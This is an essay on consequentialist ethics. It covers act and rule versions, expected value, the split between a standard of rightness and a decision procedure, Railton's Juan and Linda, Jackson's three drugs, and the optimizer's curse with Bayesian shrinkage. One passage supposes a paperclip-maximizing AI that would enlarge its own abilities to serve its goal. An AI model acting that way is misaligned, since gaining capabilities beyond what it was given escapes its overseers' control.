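# Consequentialism as a guide to action: checking conduct against outcomes and choosing which outcomes count

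## What consequentialism claims and what it leaves open

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences, either those of the act itself or those of something related to it, such as the motive behind it or a rule that covers it. Under deontological theories, its main rivals, some duties bind a person whatever the consequences. A deontologist can hold that having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic consequentialists give the past promise no weight of its own and think breaking it is wrong because of the effect on other people.

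Anyone who wants to do good has reason to like consequentialism, because people can observe results. They can predict what an act will do, carry it out, see what happened and do better next time. It is less clear whether this works in practice. A standard of rightness (what makes acts right) need not also be a decision procedure (how an agent actually chooses), and some of the consequences that help determine whether an act was right may be impossible to foresee or observe.

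### Consequentialism and utilitarianism

The best-known consequentialists are the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, and people often use "consequentialism" and "utilitarianism" as synonyms. But utilitarians add a claim about what is good. These three held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, and that everyone's pleasure and pain count equally. A consequentialist can instead think that morality is about creating as much freedom as possible, or about the survival of the species, to take two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. The bare definition excludes so little that it also covers someone who thinks an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Stanford encyclopedia also breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven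 claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a person can drop several and keep the rest.

In *The Definition of Consequentialism*, Horta, O'Brien and Teran (2022) surveyed specialists on what a theory must claim to count as consequentialist. They wrote to 116 scholars, and 34 answered. Sixteen of the 34 chose a definition on which rightness depends completely on the goodness or badness of consequences, without requiring agents to maximize anything or to judge consequences from a neutral standpoint instead of their own. Only three chose the definition that includes both requirements, which surprised Horta and colleagues because it is very common in the literature. The respondents were few and self-selected, and Horta and colleagues think there is no true definition to discover. The survey's practical use is in sorting objections. The complaint that consequentialism demands too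 much applies to versions that require maximizing, and the complaint that it leaves no room for favouring one's friends applies to versions that require neutrality.

### What any version must settle

In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee (2020) points out that assessing something by the good outcomes it produces leaves at least four questions open: what is being assessed, what makes an outcome good, how the good should be distributed among people, and whether to assess the thing directly by its own consequences or indirectly through something else, such as a code of rules. He sets aside a fifth question, whether actual or expected consequences count.

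Act and rule consequentialists can reach opposite verdicts on the same act. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people along a short river throw their garbage into it. One more bag makes no difference to the river, and throwing it in saves a drive to the dump, so an act consequentialist, who judges the act by its own consequences, seems bound to approve of it. Yet everyone would be better off with a clean river. A rule consequentialist calls an act wrong if it breaks the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, and therefore holds that the bag should go to the dump even if nobody else goes there. Act consequentialists find it odd to judge one act by the consequences of something else.

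Motives raise a similar difficulty. A nurse who cares deeply about whoever is in front of her may be a better nurse for it, but may still stay too long with one patient on a crowded night. The philosopher Julia Driver thinks a consequentialist can approve of the motive and criticize the act. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith use the term global consequentialism for the view that everything, including acts, motives and rules, should be assessed directly by its consequences. Derek Parfit included even the climate and the colour of our eyes among the things to be assessed this way.

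McElwee thinks this goes too far and gives a counterexample about belief. A detective with a suspect in custody would sleep better if he believed the man guilty, but only evidence can give him a reason to believe it. An agent that hopes to correct itself by results depends on McElwee being right about this, because a forecast it holds for comfort will not improve when the results come in.

Consequentialists disagree as much as anyone about what makes an outcome good (pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a longer list that includes knowledge and friendship). They also disagree about what to do with a ranking of acts. A maximizer holds that only the best available act is right. A scalar consequentialist says only that some acts are better than others, and by how much. McElwee proposes reading the theory as a claim about what we have most reason to do, separate from obligation, which brings blame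 and guilt with it. The forum post *Consequentialism is for making decisions* makes the related point that whether to condemn somebody is another decision with its own consequences. A ranking may be all that self-correction requires. To do better next time, an agent needs to know that an alternative was better and roughly by how much, but doesn't need to settle whether to feel guilty.

### Actual and expected outcomes

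Alice reasonably believes that a bus ticket will help a runaway teenager who wants to go home, so she buys one. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. If an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this but add that she is blameless because she could not have foreseen the crash. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judge an act by the consequences the agent foresaw, or by those the agent could have foreseen. These two tests give different results when people are careless. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot on it, and they fall ill. He foresaw no harm, but he would have if he had been paying attention.

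The usual way to make "expected" precise is to compute an act's expected value: the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an act *a* with *n* possible outcomes,

EV(*a*) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* if the agent does *a*, and vᵢ is the value of that outcome. The outcomes must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to one. A 10% chance of some good result is then worth a tenth of the result itself. On the expected-value version of consequentialism, the right act is the one with the highest EV.

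Judging a choice by its actual outcome can conflict with judging it by its expected value. In an invented case, an aid officer has money for one of two projects in a dry district. A borehole has an 80% chance of supplying 500 households with clean water and a 20% chance of supplying none. Filters would certainly supply 300. If each household supplied counts as one unit of value, the borehole has an expected value of 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 0 = 400, against 300 for the filters. She drills, and the hole is dry. Her choice was right by expected value but wrong by actual outcome, since the filters would have supplied 300 households. The dry hole does not prove that her estimate was bad, because she had put the chance of failure at one in five.

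The formula does not specify where the probabilities come from. Suppose a machine tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands the same way up. Someone who knows this, but not which way, can reasonably put heads at 50%, even though the objective chance is either 100% or zero. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example and a harder one, in which a collector for "Tuberculosis Aid" hands a man a pamphlet that describes the group's evil plans on its second page. He assumes that the group fights tuberculosis, does not care, and gives nothing without reading the pamphlet. A reasonable estimate would have favored refusing, but he never made one. One can still call his refusal right, or one can require that the agent actually reach the reasonable conclusion first. An agent that wants to improve should probably hold itself to the stricter test, since indifference will not keep leading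 to good decisions.

Some philosophers keep both standards and treat "right" as ambiguous. Suppose a doctor prescribes the pill that any responsible doctor would choose, but it harms the patient because of a rare and previously unknown virus. On this view, the prescription was objectively wrong but morally right. An agent that wants to learn from experience needs both notions, because it must choose based on what it expects, while its feedback (information about results that it can use to change later choices) concerns what actually happened.

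### Three uses of the word

Consequentialism here means a theory of right and wrong, but the word has other uses. *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can), distinguishes three meanings. One is the ethical theory. Another is a description of how some agents choose, which the post associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The third is the habit of reasoning with explicit probabilities, costs and benefits, as when somebody compares charities on a spreadsheet.

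The description of agents is the least familiar of these. In Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an online explainer, an agent reasons as a consequentialist when it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does this within the game of chess. The agent can prefer any kind of outcome. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. Inferring that it would improve its own abilities if it could requires assuming that it can forecast the results with and without the improvement, expects more paperclips with it, and chooses on that basis.

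The paperclip maximizer can choose by predicted outcomes without being a consequentialist in ethics, because it need not have any view about what is right. It need not reason in explicit costs and benefits either; its forecasts could be as wordless as a cat's when it judges a jump. A person can also accept the ethical theory without forecasting outcomes or calculating costs and benefits. A kind woman may believe that only consequences make acts right, yet visit a sick neighbour because she is fond of him. She works out no probabilities, and on most days she forecasts nothing, because kindness is a habit with her. Explicit cost-benefit reasoning can also occur without the other two. A civil servant who believes that promises bind whatever the consequences may fill in a cost-benefit table because procedure requires one, then approve a road because his ministry had already promised it.

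The forum post's author suspects that mixing up these uses does harm by persuading people that they must optimize everything all the time, and connects this with burnout among effective altruists. The author had no data to support this guess, and a commenter doubted that burnout was more common among effective altruists than among other ambitious professionals.

Some systems respond to past results without forecasting future ones. Arbital notes that a program that learns to play Pong may have no model of what moving the paddle does and may only repeat the moves that won before. Natural selection similarly keeps whatever reproduced in the past. Arbital calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist", and they differ from systems that really forecast in how they respond when the environment changes. Natural selection shaped human genes in a world without birth control and did not immediately adjust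 when people began to use it.

### The aspiring consequentialist

If consequentialists need not calculate, what distinguishes them in practice may be error correction. An appendix to *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things* credits this suggestion to a friend of its author. The friend observes that when people defend a rule in a case where following it looks harmful, they often argue that sticking to it does better in the long run, which is itself an appeal to consequences. Consequentialists use the same argument to reject acts whose immediate results look attractive, so the argument does not distinguish them.

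This passing remark fails as a definition of the ethical theory, because a person can accept the theory and never check results. Deontologists also correct their errors. One who keeps forgetting her promises may buy a diary, but she is checking her conduct against her duties, while a consequentialist would check it against outcomes. Correction by outcomes is not enough to make something consequentialist either, since the Pong program does that too. The remark still has some academic support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard of rightness can help people choose among decision procedures and refine them with experience, even if nobody applies it directly when acting.

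With those repairs, the suggestion describes a recognizable kind of agent for which philosophers have no established name. We can call it an aspiring consequentialist. It aims to bring about the best outcomes, knows that it does so imperfectly, and uses evidence about outcomes to correct its conduct. Such an agent can be a person, an organization or a machine, and it doesn't have to calculate. The kind woman qualifies if she wants her visits to do good, notices that they tire her neighbour, and starts to come less often. The paperclip maximizer does not qualify, however well it learns, because it aims at paperclips rather than at what is best.

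Such an agent goes through five steps, which for the aid officer would run as follows.

1. Target: she settles what she is ultimately trying to bring about, say fewer illnesses from dirty water.
2. Forecast: she estimates what each project might do and how likely each result is.
3. Choice: she picks a project, by comparing expected values or by some rule, such as drilling only where a neighbouring village has struck water.
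4. Observation: she finds out what happened, probably by counting the households supplied, which is a measure of her target and not the target itself.
5. Revision: she changes something for next time, or decides that nothing needs changing.

It can be hard to decide what to revise. After the dry hole, the officer could lower her 80% estimate, adopt a different rule for choosing, or decide that the number of households supplied was a poor stand-in for health. She could also blame bad luck and drill again. It would help to know what would have happened if she had bought the filters (the counterfactual), but she can never check her estimate that they would have reached 300 households.

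## Why the right act and the right way to decide can differ

After the dry hole, the aid officer might stop comparing expected values and drill only where a neighbouring village has already struck water. This would change how she decides, but not necessarily what she thinks makes a decision right. She could still believe that the right project is the one that does the most good, and use the rule because she suspects it will lead her to that project more often than her own estimates would.

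### From Mill to Bales

Early critics of utilitarianism objected that nobody has time to work out how each act will affect the general happiness. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people have had the whole of human history to learn what different kinds of act tend to lead to. Sailors use a nautical almanac calculated beforehand instead of doing the astronomy at sea. Mill thought that people similarly go through life with "secondary principles", such as the rules against murder and theft, which draw on past experience of what makes people happy. He expected these principles to keep improving, and thought people should go back to the first principle, utility, when two secondary ones conflict.

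Henry Sidgwick extended the point from rules to motives. *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (Ord, 2008) quotes him as allowing that the end that makes acts right need not be the end people consciously aim at. If people produce more happiness by acting out of affection than out of universal benevolence, a utilitarian should welcome the affection. *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit, 2024) repeats an older remark by the jurist John Austin that no sound utilitarian ever expected a lover to kiss his mistress for the sake of the common good.

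The distinction got its modern wording from Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*. Critics had argued that act utilitarianism must be unacceptable, because people who try to apply it to concrete situations run into practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales replied that these critics were confusing an account of what makes right acts right with a procedure for making decisions. This is a bolder defence than Mill's. Mill claimed that humanity had in fact compiled a usable almanac, whereas Bales's separation would protect the theory even if nobody could compile one. (R. M. Hare later built a theory of two levels of moral thinking on much the same distinction.)

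### Juan and Linda

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes the sort of person who could live by a standard without constantly applying it. He defines subjective consequentialism as the view that, whenever people face a choice, they should try to determine which available act would most promote the good and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it would in fact most promote the good, however the agent arrives at it. A sophisticated consequentialist has a standing commitment to leading the life that objective consequentialism favours, but no special attachment to any one way of making decisions.

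Railton gives examples of calculation leading to a worse outcome. A timid employee knows that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker must not reflect on the value of keeping her concentration. In some emergencies, the best outcome requires acting before there is time to deliberate. It therefore makes sense to acquire a habit of helping at once, even though the habit will sometimes lead to a mistake that a moment's thought would have prevented.

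Railton points out in a note that acting rightly more often is not quite enough to justify such a habit, because some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, two imaginary lifeguards each face a hundred emergencies. One dives in at once. She does the best thing 90 times, for a gain of 10 each time, and makes 10 rash mistakes that lose 50 each, so her total is 900 − 500 = 400. The other stops to think. She does the best thing 70 times and otherwise arrives too late to do good or harm, so her total is 70 × 10 = 700. The second lifeguard does more good even though she acts rightly less often.

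Railton's main example is marriage. John is a devoted husband. When a friend praises him, he explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows his wife Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt to hear this. Juan, who is just as devoted, answers similar praise with "I love Linda. I even like her." When the friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that those who try to save it by themselves tend to burn out.

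Juan's motives satisfy what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He does not usually do things for Linda because they are right, but if he came to believe he could not morally justify his way of life, he would try to change it. His moral views can therefore affect how he lives even though he isn't thinking about them when he buys her a birthday present. Railton doesn't expect anyone to satisfy the condition perfectly, since people know too little about how their lives affect the world.

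In Railton's example, Juan and Linda are a couple who live apart and usually meet every other week. One week Linda is low, and Juan decides to make an extra trip. The fare would have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Railton stipulates that this would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt. Juan knows this and could send the money if he tried, but he goes to see Linda. Railton concludes that Juan acted wrongly but may still have the character he ought to have. To have stayed at home, Juan would have had to be less devoted to Linda, and he might also have been more cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life.

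### The doctor's three drugs

Juan knows which act is best and does something else. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor in the opposite position. Jill has three drugs for her patient John. Drug A will relieve his condition without completely curing it. One of B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she has no way to tell which is which. With invented values of 100 for a cure, 80 for relief and 0 for death, and an even chance that either B or C is the cure, her choice looks like this:

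| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Drug A is certainly not the best act, since in both columns some other drug does better by 20. Yet any sane doctor would prescribe A, which has the highest expected value. The instruction "do what is in fact best" is useless to Jill, because the best drug is either B or C and she doesn't know which. "Do what is most likely to be best" is worse than useless. A has no chance of being best, while B and C each have one chance in two, so a doctor who followed that instruction would risk her patient's life on an even chance.

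Like Jackson, Pettit concludes that rightness should depend on the consequences an agent could rationally expect, since a criterion of right action should apply to the agent at the time of choice. Someone who judges acts by their actual outcomes can still advise Jill to choose A, by saying that it is the wrong act but the one a good decision procedure would select. I suspect the difference between these two views would matter to few doctors.

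A standard based on expected value is still different from a decision procedure. Drug A has the highest expected value whether or not Jill calculates it, and she may choose it because she never gambles with patients' lives. Railton says in a footnote that he could make almost the same case with expected values in place of actual outcomes. Fred Feldman, who also discusses Jill and John, argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility. The table makes the calculation look easier than it is. A doctor with a real patient would have to list the possible treatments and doses, then the possible results of each, and find a probability and a value for every result.

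Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, tries to use the objection from ignorance against the actual-outcome standard itself. In his example, he is about to go to the cinema when he realizes that he could spend the money on a lottery ticket, win a million dollars and give it to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets are unsold, buyers may choose their number, and the winning number happens to be 4711. He can ask for that number, so by the actual-outcome standard he ought to, and going to the cinema is wrong. Bergström finds this absurd. He thinks that if people ought to do something, they must be able to find out what it is.

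Judging acts by their expected value removes part of the absurdity. If Bergström knows that the winning ticket is among the ten thousand, each ticket is worth a hundred dollars on average, so buying one may well be better than going to the cinema, but he has no reason to ask for 4711. Defenders of the actual-outcome standard will say that they never offered it as advice. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the standard is false. It is less comforting to someone who hopes to improve, because learning after the draw that 4711 was the right ticket will not help him in the next lottery.

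### Deciding how long to decide

Jill may have more options than the three drugs. Pettit notes that an agent choosing between two acts would sometimes do better to decide first whether to look for more information. Suppose a laboratory could tell Jill which drug is the cure, but the delay would make John's outcome 5 units worse. Testing and then curing him would be worth 95, more than the 80 from drug A. If the delay made his outcome 25 units worse, testing would be worth only 75, and she should prescribe A today.

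But thinking about whether to test also takes time, so it seems Jill should first decide how long to deliberate. To do that well, she should decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. An agent who had to settle all these questions by calculation would never treat the patient.

Railton answers that it is often best not to ask how long to deliberate. People can instead develop standing dispositions to spend more or less time on a decision depending on how important it seems, how much information they have and how predictable the choice is. Most people already have such dispositions. They don't deliberate about which shoelace to tie first, but they will put up with a long discussion about buying a house.

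This stops the regress, because a disposition can set a limit without a further decision, but the limit may not be sensible. A doctor who agonizes over every rash and hurries through chest pains also has a standing disposition about how long to think. Any reason she has to believe it is a bad one will probably have to come from what happens to her patients.

### Judging procedures by their consequences

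Global consequentialists judge decision procedures by their consequences, just as they judge acts. In *Global Consequentialism*, Pettit and Smith (2000) hold that the right motives for someone to have are those it would be most valuable to have, out of all the motives the person might have had. By the same reasoning, the right decision procedure is the one it would be best for the agent to have.

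Ord noticed that this is incomplete until someone specifies what is supposed to happen to the thing being judged. A set of motives can be the best for Jane to have without being the best for her to aspire to, or for somebody else to instil in her. He calls these different roles, and defines "better" relative to them:

x is better than y in role r if and only if the outcome that would occur if x were in role r is better than the outcome that would occur if y were in role r.

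He adds that x and y must be real alternatives, so that if one filled the role, the other would not. The roles matter a good deal for decision procedures. A hospital might do best to teach junior doctors a stricter rule than it wants them to follow, if it expects them to relax the rule a little in practice.

The words "would occur" in Ord's definition also matter. In his example, Brian is deciding whether to stay at home or go to the pub. The best outcome is that he stays home and works, but if he stays home he will in fact slump in front of the television, which is worse than going to the pub. On Ord's account, Brian ought to go to the pub rather than stay at home, and he also ought to stay at home and work rather than go to the pub. Ord sees no conflict because the two claims compare different alternatives. Someone choosing between decision procedures faces the same problem. Careful calculation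 may be the best procedure for an agent that would see it through, but a poor one for an agent that would get tired halfway and guess.

Juan's extra trip raises a similar difficulty. A global consequentialist says that he ought to have sent the money, and also that he ought to have the character that led him not to. Gitlesen (2016) gives a sharper version, in which the best motives are so strong that having them makes the best act causally impossible. Greaves (2020), who defends global consequentialism in *Global consequentialism*, says this "inconsistency objection" is the most common one against the view. Ord's treatment of Brian suggests one reply, that both verdicts can be true because one compares sending the money with travelling and the other compares a devoted Juan with a less devoted one. The verdicts are still awkward to live by, since Juan will not act on both.

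Ord also describes an earlier theory of Feldman's that avoids the awkwardness. It holds that people ought to do whatever they do in the best possible future still open to them. Since one future contains all of these acts, a person can always do them together. But the theory's advice suits someone who will go on to do everything else right. Ord imagines a weak-willed person who could do a tiny amount of good by resisting a long series of temptations, and would cause a calamity by giving in to any of them. Under Feldman's theory, this person should still try to resist. To choose a procedure it can follow, an agent also has to predict its own lapses.

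Some doubt that it makes sense to call a procedure right in this way. The blog post *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009) objects that the most fortunate procedure to have is not necessarily the most rational one, so a global consequentialist gives the wrong answer to someone who asks which procedure it is rational to use. McElwee thinks claims about the right motives or rules are most plausible as claims about what people have reason to do.

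Thornley, in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, argues that act consequentialists can do without the extension altogether. He considers Sarah, a doctor who secretly kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients, in circumstances where act consequentialists must call the killing right. Most people feel that something is badly wrong with Sarah. A global consequentialist can say that her motives are wrong, because ruthless people do more harm in ordinary situations. An act consequentialist might say that she ought to develop better motives, but Ord had objected that this takes time. If Sarah starts becoming compassionate now, she won't perform the killing, and she will still be ruthless for a long time afterwards. Thornley replies that the killing is evidence about her other acts, because only an unusually ruthless person would do it,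 and such a person has probably acted wrongly before and probably will again.

It matters little to an aspiring consequentialist whether decision procedures can be right or only better and worse. Thornley's point about evidence is more useful to it. By consequentialist standards, Sarah's act is right but is evidence of a flaw in how she makes decisions, while Juan's act is wrong but is evidence of something good about him.

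### A theory that advises against itself

If people do the most good by thinking about something other than doing good, consequentialism can seem to have no practical role. Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing when it implies that people should believe a different theory. Consequentialism could plausibly be self-effacing. The Oxford dissertation *Consequentialism and Decision Procedures* (2005) suggests that a consequentialist may have to avoid calculation altogether. In *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, Smith considers the worry that if enough people tried to maximize impartial value, they would all give up the projects that make their lives worth living, leaving everyone worse off.

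Railton imagines an extreme case in which an all-knowing demon punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality. He accepts that consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. In his view this would not make consequentialism false, because the conditions under which a theory is true differ from the conditions under which people should accept it. Similarly, a patient may recover better if he overestimates his chances, but his estimate is still wrong.

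I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the theory's truth, but it has a drawback that Railton doesn't dwell on. Suppose everyone forgets consequentialism and the demon then loses his power. The Kantians have no reason to notice that their morality has stopped producing the best consequences, because as far as they remember, they didn't adopt it for its consequences. Juan is in a better position because, although he rarely consults his standard, he still has it and would change his life if he thought it required him to. An aspiring consequentialist can stop calculating and still correct itself, but if it also gives up the standard, it will have to rely on someone else to correct it.

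Vinding (2023), in *A Gödelesque argument against being a pure consequentialist*, argues that people who give weight only to consequentialism can never refute it, provided the theory is consistent, because everything they could appeal to derives from it. "We cannot measure a yardstick with itself," he writes. He also offers some tentative reasons to think that holding a single standard makes people rigid and less trustworthy. His argument depends on a narrow definition of a pure consequentialist. Someone can believe that only consequences make acts right and also that evidence and argument bear on whether this is true, whatever good or harm comes of believing it. Most consequentialists probably accept both. But he is right that watching outcomes will not by itself reveal a mistake about which outcomes are good.

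### Keeping the theory secret

A theory that is best for some people to believe may not be best for everyone. Sidgwick thought it could be right to do something and recommend it privately, even when it would be wrong to advocate it in public. In the resulting arrangement, a few people know the real standard and manage everyone else's simpler moral beliefs. Bernard Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors.

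Even in everyday choices, a consequentialist can be tempted to teach others a rule that he does not follow himself. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss greenhouse gases, where the good that people get from activities that cause emissions does not seem to outweigh the harm of climate change. A consequentialist who believes that his own flight makes no difference might want everyone else to believe that flying is wrong. Under Ord's distinction between roles, "the best rule for me to follow" can differ from "the best rule for me to teach".

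Some philosophers would rule this out with a publicity condition, which says roughly that people must always be able to recognize the true moral theory and announce it without violating it. Railton replies that this condition begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts the acts of adopting and spreading a moral theory from assessment by their consequences. He adds that any way of deciding could lead to manipulation. For example, a different demon could increase abuse whenever people followed Kant's categorical imperative.

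Examples involving demons do little to answer Williams, because his complaint is about how real people would behave if they believed the theory. A more practical reply is that secrecy usually has bad consequences. Vinding argues that pretending not to be a consequentialist invites justified distrust and probably damages the pretender's own thinking. Officials who hide their real reasons also prevent others from correcting those reasons, and such officials are the people most likely to need correction. This makes a strong case for openness in ordinary circumstances, but it does not show that concealment is wrong in principle, so a person who thinks that deceiving others is wrong even when it works will still have an objection.

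### Friendship on conditions

*The Alienation Objection* adapts a case from Michael Stocker in which you visit a friend in hospital and he thanks you for your concern. You reply that it wasn't personal and that you had calculated you could do more good by cheering him up, since the soup kitchen was fully staffed that day. Railton's Juan would not say or think this. But Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton misidentifies the source of the alienation. In their view, the disposition that governs the friendship alienates a consequentialist from friends, and Juan still has that disposition.

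Suppose a man dines with a colleague every Thursday and enjoys it. He never thinks about his career at dinner, but he would stop coming if the colleague left the promotions committee. The colleague would be hurt to learn this, even though the man's motives at dinner are just what they seem. Cocking and Oakley think that the conditions under which someone would end a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is.

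Railton had already argued that a commitment can be both conditional and real. Most friendships would not survive every possible change, and a parent can love two children for their own sakes without being able to put both first. He puts the burden on the objector to show that Juan's particular condition would destroy the marriage. That condition applies to Juan's life as a whole. Juan takes the extra trip even though he knows the money would do more good elsewhere, so his commitment to Linda does not depend on a fresh comparison with Oxfam every other week. But it would not survive if he came to believe that the marriage was morally indefensible. Some people will find that chilling, while others wouldn't want a husband whose commitment lacked this condition.

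Other replies try to make concern for a friend part of what a consequentialist values. *The Alienation Objection* describes Richard Yetter Chappell's view that overall well-being matters only because each individual matters. On this view, the right reason to visit a friend in hospital is that it will cheer them up, although you would have a stronger reason to help others if you could do them more good. When I act out of a friend's concern, Pettit counts the friendship I give you among the consequences of my act. A warm visit and a calculated one therefore have different consequences, even if the visitor says the same words and brings the same gift. This helps explain why the manner of deciding matters. But people cannot produce sincere concern on request, and Railton remarks that it is easier to say "I'm sorry" than to say it and mean it, so Pettit's view also makes the best act harder to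 perform.

Jackson's paper gives a more modest reason for attending to one's nearest and dearest. People can better predict the results of their acts when those acts affect a small and familiar group. Juan knows what will cheer Linda up but knows much less about a well in a village he has never seen. He can rely on Oxfam's information, so how far his own ignorance excuses him depends on how good that information is.

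### Finding out which procedure works

Railton says that it is an empirical question, "though not an easy one", which ways of deciding people should use and when. He hints at a method in an earlier passage on happiness. Someone who finds that aiming at happiness doesn't work might look at which people like him seem happiest, notice that they are strongly loyal to their friends, and try to become a more loyal friend. If his friendships then got worse or he became less happy, he would reconsider.

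An aspiring consequentialist could do something similar, but it would be harder. People can often tell whether they are happy, but Juan cannot directly observe how much good his devotion to Linda does in the world, or compare it with the good he would do if he were less devoted. His extra trip doesn't help him judge, because he should expect to act wrongly now and then whether he has the best character he could have or a worse one. To find out which he has, he would need evidence from many choices and some idea of how things would have gone if he had habitually chosen differently.

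## How forecasts of consequences mislead, and when rules do better

Juan has to choose how to live before he has that evidence, so he can only forecast. People forecast badly when they are careless or biased, but even an honest and careful forecaster should expect disappointment, because she chooses the option with the most favourable estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

In an invented case, an aid officer estimates the value of ten projects, not knowing that none of them would do any good. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning that her errors average out to zero, but the errors have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) of 1. Some projects look better than they are and others look worse. She picks the one that looks best, which on average will appear to be worth 1.54.

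Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, named this effect and measured it. They compare each estimate with the option's "true value", the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. Someone who always picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if no estimate is biased when taken alone. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints their figures for options that are all equally good:

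| Options compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average disappointment, in standard deviations | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

With thirty options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations. An agent who searches widely for the best way to do good can therefore expect more disappointment than one who compares only two options.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof. Write V for an option's estimate and μ for its true value, let *c* be the option with the highest estimate, and let *b* be the option that is truly best. Then

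V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than *b*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *c*. Since the estimate of *b* is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

The curse weakens as the true values of the options move further apart. When Smith and Winkler simulated three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best-looking option was truly the best 73% of the time, and the average disappointment was 0.54. With a spacing of three standard deviations, these figures were 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave disappointments of 0.22 and 0.00, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected because of a mistake in their simulation.

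Choosing the option with the highest estimate also leads to less overestimation when the estimates share errors. Suppose an officer is choosing between two equally good projects, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, and the officer will pick a project whose estimate is too high. If both errors come from the same guess about rainfall, both estimates will be too high half the time and too low the other half, so the errors cancel out on average.

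An inflated estimate does not always lead to a bad choice. The officer with ten worthless projects loses nothing by picking one over another. But if running a project costs the equivalent of 1, she will go ahead with one about 82% of the time, even though she should run none of them.

The curse can also lead her to choose the wrong option when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine have unreliable labels that read anything from 36 to 60, but each of these boxes holds 45 coins. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 therefore gets five fewer coins than the reliably labelled box holds.

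### Discounting the noisiest estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the agent would have expected of such an option before analysing it. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions (bell curves), the calculation is

adjusted estimate = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average value of comparable options, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate V. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate toward m, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. The ten worthless projects do not differ in true value, so τ and w are both zero, and all ten estimates correctly shrink to zero.

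To continue the invented case, suppose comparable water projects supply 300 households on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The officer is now considering a deep borehole and some pipe repairs:

| Project | Raw estimate | Error (σ) | Weight (w) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep borehole | 700 | 300 | 0.1 | 340 |
| Pipe repairs | 400 | 100 | 0.5 | 350 |

The borehole looked much better at first, but after shrinkage the repairs look slightly better. If the two estimates had been equally noisy, shrinkage would have left their order unchanged, but she would still have had to budget for fewer households than she had first hoped to supply.

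Ben-Haim notes that it is hard to know where to get the prior. One answer is to estimate it from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. It works best when there are many options to learn from. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) evaluated a version of it at Meta Platforms and report less bias than with existing methods, even when their modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. An officer with two projects and patchy records has far less data for estimating a prior.

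Adjusting the estimates solves the problem if the officer has the right prior and knows how noisy her estimates are, because the adjusted figures are then correct on average given everything she knew when she chose. Some readers of the LessWrong post objected that adjusted estimates are just more estimates, so the problem recurs. It can recur if she has to guess at the noise, because she will then tend to pick projects whose noise she has underestimated.

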